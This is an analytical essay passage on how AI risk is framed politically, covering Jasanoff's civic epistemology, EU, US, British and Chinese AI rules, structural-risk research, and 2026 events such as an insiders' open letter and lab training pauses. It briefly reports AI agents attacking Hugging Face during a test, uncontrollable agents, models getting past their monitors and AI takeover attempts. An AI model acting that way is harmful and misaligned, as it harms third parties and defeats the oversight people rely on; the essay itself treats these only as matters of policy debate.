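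Probability estimates could close argument if officials adopted a threshold, for example by approving any model with an estimated chance of catastrophe below 1 in 10,000. An official could then say that the estimate had settled the matter, and someone who objected to the model's purpose would have to argue about whether the true figure was 1 in 9,000 or 1 in 11,000. *Divining Risk* (Spivey, 2025) compares risk assessment to ancient divination, in which experts made a decision look legitimate while allowing themselves and the ruler to avoid responsibility for it. The comparison is unfair to forecasters who publish their reasons and let others score their forecasts.

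Researchers can avoid giving that impression by also asking people what they think should happen. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. This is an opinion about policy, so a citizen can disagree with it without offering a rival forecast.

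## Whether countries frame AI risk differently, and why

A risk estimate that satisfies people in one country may not satisfy people in another. Suppose a company reports that a new AI model gave dangerous answers in 2 of 1,000 tests. In the United States, rival experts might attack the method until a court had to decide. British ministers might ask a respected scientist to investigate, while German ministers might set up a committee with seats for industry, unions and consumer groups. These are caricatures, but they roughly follow differences Jasanoff described in *Designs on Nature* (2005), her book on biotechnology policy in the United States, Britain, Germany and the European Union.

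The book's central idea is civic epistemology. Jasanoff's *Civic Epistemologies* stresses that cultures differ in what people expect of the state's knowledge and reasoning. If she is right, governments that all talk about risk can still disagree about what would show that a risk is acceptable. The framing critique might therefore hold in some countries but not others.

### Whom to believe

In *Judgment Under Siege* (2005), Jasanoff argues that people can trust expert advice because of the knowledge behind it, the person who gives it, or the committee that produces it. She thinks each of the three countries relies too much on one of these.

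Americans focus on experts' knowledge. They expect experts to have high professional standing and to keep science apart from politics, so opponents constantly accuse experts of political bias. In 2003 the White House budget office proposed closer supervision of how agencies' science is reviewed. It received 187 written responses, about two thirds critical, and kept the core of the plan. American law encourages such disputes. A 1946 act lets courts review agencies' decisions, and political interests of all kinds have used it to contest the facts behind those decisions, as Jasanoff recounts in *Back from the Brink* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2017).

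In Britain, an expert's authority depends more on a record of good judgement and public service. This works badly when a problem is too complex for a small group of trusted people, as BSE was. German committees try to include every relevant viewpoint, and legislation often specifies who sits on them. But once a committee exists, citizens outside it have little chance to intervene.

The countries also prefer different kinds of evidence. In *A New Climate for Society*, Jasanoff (2010) notes that American officials often base environmental standards on mathematical models, and that British officials in the twentieth century were reluctant to infer human health risks from animal tests, which Americans and Germans accepted more readily. She tentatively suggests that a diverse and sceptical public wants impersonal proof. Porter explains the Army engineers' calculations in a similar way.

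| | United States | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people test a claim | Opposing experts challenge it, often in court | Trusted people examine the evidence, preferably something observable | A committee reasons towards a shared judgement |
| How experts show objectivity | By keeping science apart from politics | By a record of sound judgement | By including every relevant viewpoint |
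| Who counts as an expert | Someone with high professional standing | Someone people trust to judge on their behalf | Someone who can speak for a wider field |

These are differences of emphasis. American law, for instance, also requires advisory committees to balance the views of their members.

### Crops and embryos

Jasanoff's main case is biotechnology. *In the democracies of DNA* (2005) compares how the three countries dealt with GM crops. A 1986 White House policy put the crops under existing laws, because officials thought regulators should judge each product and not the technique behind it. By 2000 the United States had almost three quarters of the world's GM cropland.

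British officials paid more attention to the process of genetic modification. After BSE they set up a broader advisory commission and held the GM Nation? debate, then approved one type of maize and refused two other crops. Germans worried about the whole programme, the alliance of science, industry and the state promoting biotechnology. A 2004 German law limited the land that farmers could plant with GM crops, created a national register, and made growers compensate neighbours whose fields they contaminated.

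Jasanoff concludes that Americans had the fewest opportunities to discuss what biotechnology was for. The British examined its environmental consequences more thoroughly but argued mostly about facts. Germans debated its moral and political purposes at length, though some would say they also set up excessive barriers to new ideas. Regulators in all three countries accepted risk assessment, so it alone can't explain why Germans discussed purposes more than Americans did. This is evidence against a simple causal version of the framing critique.

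Civic epistemology seems better at predicting how a country will argue than how strict its decisions will be. Britain was the most reluctant of the three to accept GM crops, but it had what many considered Europe's most permissive policy on embryo research, which it allowed up to about 14 days after fertilisation. In the United States, private fertility clinics were almost unregulated, yet President George W. Bush restricted federal money for research on embryonic stem cells. Jasanoff explains this exception by his need to keep religious voters. She is probably right, but a theory of national culture becomes hard to test if its defenders can attribute the cases that don't fit to elections.

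### Four sets of AI rules

The European Union's AI Act somewhat reflects the German preference for clear categories. Legislators decided in advance which uses to ban, such as some forms of social scoring, and which to class as high-risk, such as software that selects job applicants. Chatbot providers mostly have to make sure people know they are talking to a machine, and most other uses carry no special duties.

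Those tiers apply to products and their uses, much as American regulators judged GM crops. The Act also has rules that depend on how developers made a model. If they used more than a set amount of computing power to train it, the law presumes that it poses a "systemic risk", and they must test it, reduce the dangers and report serious incidents. The accompanying code of practice names four such risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Developers are supposed to look for others too, which could include unemployment.

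The tiers treat job displacement oddly. A system that an employer uses to choose which 20 of 100 call-centre workers to dismiss is high-risk, but if the employer replaces all 100 with a chatbot, the main duty under the Act is to tell customers it is a chatbot.

In the United States, companies generally act first, and professionals and courts check them later. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (2025) describes a patchwork of federal agencies, such as those for medicines and road safety, alongside state bodies. The White House Accord adds only voluntary commitments. Some state and local laws are binding. A 2025 California law requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York City requires employers who use automated tools to screen job applicants to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias each year. Such an audit could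 show that a hiring tool treats women unfairly, but it would not assess whether the employer should be hiring fewer people.

Britain has no general AI law and leaves most uses to existing regulators for finance, medicines and data. For the most advanced models, it relies on the AI Security Institute, a state body that tries to make models misbehave and records what happens. The institute depends on companies' cooperation for access to the models. This approach fits the British preference for observable evidence and trusted public servants, but the United States has a similar testing centre, so the fit is weak evidence for a distinctively British style.

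In China, the Cyberspace Administration and the industry ministry take the lead. Companies must register many public chatbots and pass a security assessment before launch, and the rules cover political content as well as safety. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) says China gives more weight than the United States or Europe to society's interests and economic competitiveness, and less to individual rights. Jasanoff developed her theory for democracies, where people who reject the government's evidence can vote, sue or protest. Many Chinese citizens can't do this safely, so it is hard to tell whether official methods match what they expect.

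### A dialogue with two names

The United States and China disagree openly about what to call AI. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September 2026, they announced talks on its risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. The US named the talks the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, because Trump considers "artificial intelligence" a poor name. He wrote that Xi seemed to like the new term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's foreign ministry kept using "artificial intelligence" and said only that it "respects the US side's wording". In Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, a ministry spokesman calls the talks an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue" and wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI.

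The planned agenda is practical, though the term "super intelligence" might suggest more distant dangers. Yeni Şafak reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology analyst Paul Triolo says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share.

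On 10 November, Bessent added that the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that the dialogue was to continue in Shenzhen, around a summit on 18 and 19 November.

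Bessent presented these plans as a way to combine competition with responsibility. The governments want to avoid an accident or a misunderstanding during the race, but the reported agenda does not cover whether to race or how fast. Chris McGuire, a former US official, told the Council on Foreign Relations that China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. The two countries therefore treat the race in much the same way, though they use different names for the technology.

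### Strategies and newspapers

An older comparison by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach (2022) found a similar mixture in policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. According to Oldenburg and Papyshev's summary, all four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive, and concluded that the state had to take the lead. They differed in the cultural, political and economic futures they described. Bareis and Katzenbach feared a "lock-in", in which governments invest because of their promises and then need the investments to pay off.

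The documents predate ChatGPT, and governments write such strategies partly to attract investors, so some similarity was to be expected. The study also can't show what officials said in private. But it suggests that governments can close off the question of whether to develop AI by promising benefits, without describing AI as a risk.

Newspapers might reveal more about what the public hears. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024. They had 42,853 after removing unsuitable outlets and articles they couldn't download. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find the articles that reported harm from AI, of which there were 16,312 from 27 countries, and to sort the harms into categories.

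Societal risks, including job losses and political deception, appeared in 50.6 per cent of these articles and existential risks in 7.2 per cent. Societal risks were the most common category in all six regions, followed by legal and rights-related risks. The share of articles mentioning societal risks ranged from 43.0 per cent in the Middle East to 55.6 per cent in Africa. Coverage could differ more by political leaning than by region. European outlets that a ratings site classed as left-wing mentioned legal and rights-related risks in 52.1 per cent of their articles, compared with 34.3 per cent for European outlets as a whole, although the left-wing group was small.

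The study could easily have missed strong national differences, even though its results look like evidence against them. It covered only articles in English, so a French or Chinese debate would appear mainly through outlets that write for foreigners. Allaham and colleagues suggest that shared news values or the technology industry's influence may also have made coverage more alike. More importantly for the framing critique, they had to drop half of their 12 categories, including the one for structure and power, because GPT-4o recognised them too unreliably. The results therefore can't show whether newspapers in some countries more often ask who controls AI.

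### Other reasons for the differences

Countries may frame risk differently because their governments are protecting domestic industries. Issues in Science and Technology's *Regulatory diversity*, a review of Jasanoff's book, observes that policymakers in every jurisdiction invoked science to justify whichever course they had chosen. American companies led the market in GM crops, which gave the United States a reason to call strict European rules unscientific. In November 2023 Germany joined France and Italy in asking the European Union to rely on codes of conduct for the developers of general AI models. France and Germany both had start-ups building such models. Germany's request is hard to reconcile with a German preference for firm law, although Germany later accepted the binding rules.

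A change of government can also alter policy much faster than culture changes. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the federal government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, then agreed the Accord with the companies in 2026. But his administration largely kept Biden's rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. Elections seem to explain the government's demands on companies better than its own use of AI.

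Legal tradition is harder to treat as a rival explanation, because Jasanoff counts Americans' readiness to sue as part of their political culture. But the constitution matters separately, because it lets states pass their own laws when Congress doesn't act. This would produce a patchwork of state laws regardless of how Americans preferred to test knowledge.

Capacity matters too, since a government can't test models without people who know how. Britain could set up its institute because it had money and skilled applicants. Poorer countries may have to accept a company's results or another government's, even if their citizens would prefer another kind of proof.

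Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing several technologies in each country. If British officials ask for similar evidence about AI, medicines and nuclear power, even though British companies have very different stakes in them, culture would be a good explanation. If officials ask for less evidence whenever a national company might lose money, industrial interest would be a better one.

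### What a counterexample would look like

Not every government treats the AI race as a risk. The US and Chinese governments treat getting ahead as a goal. Trump does not want to share America's lead, and *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* describes China's governance plans as part of an effort to lead the world in AI by 2030. Calling the race a risk in either country would widen the debate, because officials would have to consider whether winning was worth the danger.

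A clear counterexample would be a government that asked whether to take part in the AI race at all and could act on the answer, as Germany did when it decided to give up nuclear power. No major AI power seems to have done this. Jasanoff's account of the German worry about programmes suggests that a parliament could start by examining what the state has promised AI companies and what it expects in return, as well as whether a model is safe.

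Counterexamples are easier to find for displacement, but mostly outside AI policy. Suppose the insurer that wanted to replace 120 of its claims handlers were in Germany. The staff's elected works council could make the company negotiate over the plan and force it to pay compensation. Since 2021, works councils have also been able to bring in an outside expert, at the company's expense, when they have to assess AI. None of this requires estimating a probability of harm. However, the council can't veto the job cuts.

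China has had a narrower rule since 2022, which requires companies that use algorithms to assign work, for example to delivery drivers, to protect the workers' pay and rest. The rule treats the workers' position as a matter of rights, though the government sets those rights and workers can't form independent unions to defend them.

A stronger example comes from the United States, where Jasanoff found the least public debate about the purposes of biotechnology. Hollywood writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI, and the agreement that ended the strike bars studios from requiring writers to use it. The writers won this through a union that could stop production, a power that most call-centre workers in any of these countries lack.

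## Whether structural-risk research already answers the critique

The Hollywood writers knew whom to bargain with, but researchers on structural risk mostly write about incentives that would act on any firm or state. Critics suspect that this lets particular people escape responsibility. The researchers can reply that they turned to incentives and institutions because other analysts had considered only faulty systems or malicious users. On that view, the critics are attacking an approach that structural-risk research has already abandoned.

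### The case that it does

Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote in 2019 that safety is "not just a technical challenge but also a political one". They thought regulation within a country usually fails because regulators lack money and competence. They also urged governments to start on shared rules in calm times, to avoid having to argue about solutions and procedures simultaneously in a crisis. Kasirzadeh calls the usual practice of separating social from existential risks "epistemically unsound". Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenues progressively, partly to subsidise human participation in important sectors, and restricting what AI systems may own. These are political remedies, and none of the three texts traces the danger to one cause.

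Dafoe had also argued with STS scholars in one of their main journals, *Science, Technology, & Human Values*, which published his paper on technological determinism in 2015. As Kulveit and colleagues summarise it, he argued that economic and military competition limits what can happen on a large scale, even if everyone is free for a while to make uncompetitive choices.

Suppose ten haulage firms of equal size could replace their drivers with software, and nine refuse. If the tenth cuts its prices by a fifth and takes the others' customers, most lorries may be driving themselves within a few years, although nine of the ten owners chose otherwise. Interviewing the owners about their motives would explain little of this. Structure in this sense means that people still make choices, but competition determines whose choices last.

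This is a strong reply to the claim that structural researchers have forgotten human agency. But the example assumes that customers are free to switch and that driverless lorries are legal. Legislators made those rules and could change them, so an account that considers only competition leaves out their choices.

### Slopes and trails

Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural danger to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may help more than asking what set the snow moving. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* makes a similar comparison, using the steepness of hiking trails. People decide where a trail goes, though not how steep a mountain is, so walkers can ask the park authority why it put the path there and who wanted it.

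Much writing about AI treats harm more like a natural hazard than the result of people's decisions. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that people will lose their influence through institutional mechanisms that "require no malice", and that institutions that see human judgement as an expensive bottleneck will "rationally optimize it away". In practice, a finance director or a minister would have to approve each step, and could be asked for reasons and held accountable even if they acted without malice.

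*Agentic AI* (2026) uses the word "depoliticization" for moving contestable questions into technical or expert forms, where people can no longer challenge them together. One of its cases is ad blocking. Between 2006 and 2011, volunteers kept lists of what to block, which anyone could read, copy or add to. By 2024, Google's Chrome browser could no longer run these lists in full, and an industry coalition was defining acceptable advertising. This explanation, based on infrastructure and standards, is as structural as anything in *Gradual Disempowerment*, but it also identifies who made the changes. Some structural writers habitually leave those people out, but the approach doesn't require it.

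### Krueger and Shah on blame

The computer scientist David Krueger, who later co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, has defended the structural category as a way of holding people responsible. Krueger (2023) wrote in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* that most existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. He thinks "accident" suggests that nobody could have foreseen the disaster, and "misuse" suggests a villain who wanted it. He expects people who should know better to go ahead because they are "willing to trade some x-risk for a large personal benefit".

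Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. To him, "structural" suggested that "there was no specific person or organization that was in the wrong". This is close to what Beck meant by organised irresponsibility, except that Beck intended the phrase as a charge against the institutions. Krueger called Shah's comment a good point and accepted that there was a rhetorical argument against the word "structural", but he still thought it often described reality better. He feared that without it, people would conclude that developers only need to be more careful, and would overlook the incentives for them to be less careful.

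Other readers also disagreed about "accident". One commenter on the copy of Krueger's post on the forum LessWrong pointed out that road-safety specialists are giving up the word because it seems to excuse drivers. Another, Steven Byrnes, answered that President Carter's commission on the accident at Three Mile Island had assigned plenty of blame. Nobody had evidence of how most people understand these terms, but a cheap survey could collect it. Researchers could describe the Uber crash as an accident to one group, a structural failure to a second and a reckless decision to a third, then ask each group who should pay.

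Legal grades of responsibility could settle part of the argument. A commenter on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* lists five, from intent, through known side effects, recklessness and negligence, down to accidents that nobody could have expected. With these grades, we can say that competition pushed a company to release a system too early and also that its directors were reckless. The incentives explain why so many directors would do the same, and the grade shows how much each is to blame.

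Critics and defenders of structural research could both quote Krueger's other comments. He wrote that people could coordinate to forgo dangerous technologies more or less indefinitely. He also thought it would be easier to agree never to build artificial general intelligence than to agree to build it only once it was safe. But he wanted the discussion to focus on extinction rather than lesser abuses of AI, because discussing those "easily becomes too political, making coordination harder". This is a very clear example of what critics call depoliticisation. Krueger's motive is practical, since people who agree on little else may agree that they don't want to die, but the topics he sets aside include most of what workers and voters would want to discuss.

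### Five questions for three texts

The table gives a verdict on whether each of three texts deals with the matters that critics say structural-risk researchers leave out, with a passage to support each verdict.

| Do the authors... | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Kulveit and colleagues | Kasirzadeh |
|---|---|---|---|
| name decision-makers? | Yes, in examples: "they felt pressured to impress the new CEO" | Only as a type: "Decision-makers at all levels will soon face pressures" | Partly: "a handful of tech conglomerates" |
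| question the purpose? | No: "These advances in AI could have profound benefits" | Partly: "we lack a compelling positive vision" | No: "rapid and unmanaged deployment of AI systems" |
| identify who gains? | Briefly: "favors big companies" | Yes: "for the sake of their future profits" | Yes: "the top 0.1% now controlling over 70% of global wealth" |
| admit non-expert knowledge? | No: "joined by social scientists and historians" | Barely: "more representative, and more robust democratic processes" | No: "gathering a diverse range of professional perspectives" |
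| treat stopping as an option? | By precedent: "from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to the Montreal Protocol" | Limits only: "will likely serve mostly as stopgaps" | Not for slow dangers: "distributed monitoring systems" |

All three texts identify who gains, so critics would be wrong to think that structural research hides the beneficiaries. Kulveit and colleagues explain that AI companies have a financial reason to resist regulation, and Kasirzadeh includes extreme inequality in her scenario.

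Structural-risk papers do less well at naming who decides. Zwetsloot and Dafoe can point to Uber's engineers and new chief executive because they describe a past event. Kulveit and colleagues write about the future, where decision-makers are harder to name. But they also predict that those who resist the pressure to automate "will eventually be displaced by those who do not", which gives a manager who believes it an excuse for automating. Kasirzadeh names governments when she discusses surveillance, citing the American PRISM programme, for example, but she does not name the companies or ministers behind the economic part of her story.

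Kulveit and colleagues deliberately decline, in a footnote, to argue over whether today's institutions "are ethical or just". This keeps the argument open to readers who disagree about justice, but it also means that they treat a cleaner who never had much influence mainly as someone with influence to lose. Near the end they admit that nobody has a good picture of how very capable AI could fit into society while people kept a meaningful say, which at least begins to raise a question about purpose. When Kasirzadeh describes the deployment of AI as unmanaged, she implies that better management might be enough.

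Structural-risk research answers the critique least well on what non-experts know. Zwetsloot and Dafoe want to bring more people into AI policy, but they mean academics. Although Kasirzadeh describes an American model of environmental oversight with public participation in a footnote, she lists risk assessment, historical precedent, expert consensus and monitoring as the ways to decide when social risks have become critical. Kulveit and colleagues would give citizens power through better ways to vote and bargain, but no way to contribute evidence.

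This omission could harm the researchers' own project, because they want early signs that people are losing influence. None of the three texts suggests asking workers such as clerks in a benefits office. A clerk would be among the first to notice that staff could no longer overrule the software, perhaps years before the change showed up in a national statistic.

As for stopping, the treaties that Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite made states give something up. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, for instance, limited American and Soviet missile defences from 1972 until the United States withdrew in 2002. Kulveit and colleagues propose limits on AI but expect people to get round them, and to try harder the more money the limits cost. Kasirzadeh reserves controls like those on nuclear weapons for superintelligence. For slow dangers she relies on her network of oversight bodies, but she doesn't specify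 who could halt anything if those bodies raised the alarm.

The questions come from the critics' side, so the test favours them. A text that explains how structural risks arise need not also discuss whether people want the technology. Three texts are also too few to represent the field, and another reader could reasonably move several of the verdicts up or down, though those on expertise would be the hardest to change.

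### Putting conflict back in

In an August 2026 critique, Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios are deterministic, and he lists social mechanisms that could redirect them. One is interpretation, as when customers wrongly believe that a sound bank is failing, withdraw their money, and so cause it to fail. Another is mobilisation, since people who owe their jobs to AI companies might form a bloc of "AI-loyalists", and people who lost their jobs to AI might organise against them. He notes that many of the workers now under threat are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier victims of automation.

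Outcomes could also vary with institutions and psychology. The European Union's job protections might absorb a shock that caused unrest elsewhere. Some people would grow attached to AI companions, while others would resist systems that seemed to restrict their freedom. Jedlička cites a study in which children bonded within days with robots that could not speak.

He calls the result a possible "social singularity", a point at which the expectation of very advanced AI changes the course of events before the technology arrives. A forecast that humans will lose control of AI could then turn out to be wrong because it led people to prevent that loss.

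This puts conflict back into the story, and Jedlička names the American companies he thinks control leading AI research, including Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia. His evidence is mostly historical analogy, which he offers as a guide to thinking and not as proof. His best-known case, the Luddites, gives his argument mixed support. These English textile workers, who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, did organise, but their direct impact was short-lived.

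Jedlička doesn't estimate how strong resistance would have to be to outweigh competition, and he allows that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before a sudden revolt. He also treats the public mainly as a force that reacts, whereas Wynne would probably ask what the protesters knew.

### A letter from the people who choose

Events in 2026 tested these ideas in practice. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026) says the signers included chief executives and chief scientists. Willison, who gives a later total of 1,324 signers, names Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter.

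The signers wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", which Fortune (2026) found slightly vague. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools, but did not ask for a pause. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they reasoned that no company or country can slow down alone.

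This treats the speed of the race as something people can choose, which the 2013 race model did not. But it leaves open who would choose. The signers wrote that "industry, government, and society at large may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). They include society but address their request to Washington, and they don't explain how anyone outside industry and government would use the option. One signer, Micah Carroll of OpenAI, feared an international race in which "no nation will win, and we will all lose together" (Deseret News, 2026). He describes the race as one between nations, although OpenAI is also racing.

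Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to two prisoners who would both do better by staying silent but each have a reason to confess. The comparison explains why good intentions may not be enough, but it omits the prosecutor, who decided what sentences to offer. Investors and governments similarly set many of the incentives for AI companies by rewarding whoever is ahead, and the companies' own directors add to the pressure by promising investors that their company will lead.

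Governments can already restrict or delay some AI models. US officials restricted Anthropic's two models in June and also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after examining what it could do, as Fortune reports. But they had no way to slow all developers at once.

In September Amodei followed the letter with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Evaluators could check whether a model was dangerous, but their role would not include judging whether anyone needed it. If companies agreed on a pace among themselves, a few competitors would be deciding for everyone else, which is one reason competition authorities distrust agreements between rivals.

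The companies also showed that they could stop on their own, at least briefly. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, after another incident, OpenAI paused further training and most other work in which its most capable models used tools. It promised to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

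These pauses are evidence against the idea that competition leaves a company no choice. But they were short or partial, and they followed security failures that could have hurt the companies too, so they don't show that a company would give up its lead for the public's sake. Each company also decided alone when to stop and what would justify restarting. The condition for restarting was about safety, and nobody had to show that the work was worth resuming.

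An earlier open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. AI Safety Newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatures. The first condition is about risk, but the second would let people refuse a safe system because they didn't want it. The second condition therefore gives a reason to consult the public, though the letter did not explain how anyone would establish public support.

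### A framed danger can still be large

A realist might object that the reasons people make a risk claim don't settle whether it is true. Suppose villagers below a dam discover that a construction company paid for the report warning of cracks because it wanted the repair contract. That explains why the report exists, and perhaps why it doesn't discuss removing the dam, but the villagers still don't know whether the dam will hold. In the same way, a critic could show that AI companies gain from talk of catastrophe, and that researchers left out half the relevant questions, without making a catastrophe any less likely. Rob Bensinger made a similar point in a comment on Krueger's post. He worried that a word like "recklessness" would start arguments about developers' psychology and distract people from the properties of the AI itself.

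Constructivists reply that some dangers, unlike cracks in a dam, depend on what people believe. A bank run, for example, consists of people acting on a belief. An AI race is a good deal like a bank run, since companies respond to what they expect of one another. When a thousand insiders announce that they would like a way to slow down, they may change those expectations and so reduce the danger. Jedlička's self-defeating forecast works in the same way. Calling the race a structural fact could increase the danger if it persuades directors that restraint is pointless.

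The reply works less well for the AI systems themselves. Whether a model can get past its monitor depends on how engineers built both, regardless of whether people call the model safe. Constructivists therefore have to concede that a danger can be real and large even if the people describing it benefit from doing so. Jedlička accepts this, since he writes that AI takeover attempts could happen independently of public debate.

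Realists have to concede that a race has no fixed level of danger to measure, because the level depends partly on what the racers believe and what governments let them do. They also have to accept that an accurate measurement wouldn't settle what to do about the danger. If the dam has a 1 in 100 chance of failing each year, the villagers could repair it, drain the reservoir or move the village, and the engineer who calculated the figure has no special right to choose for them.
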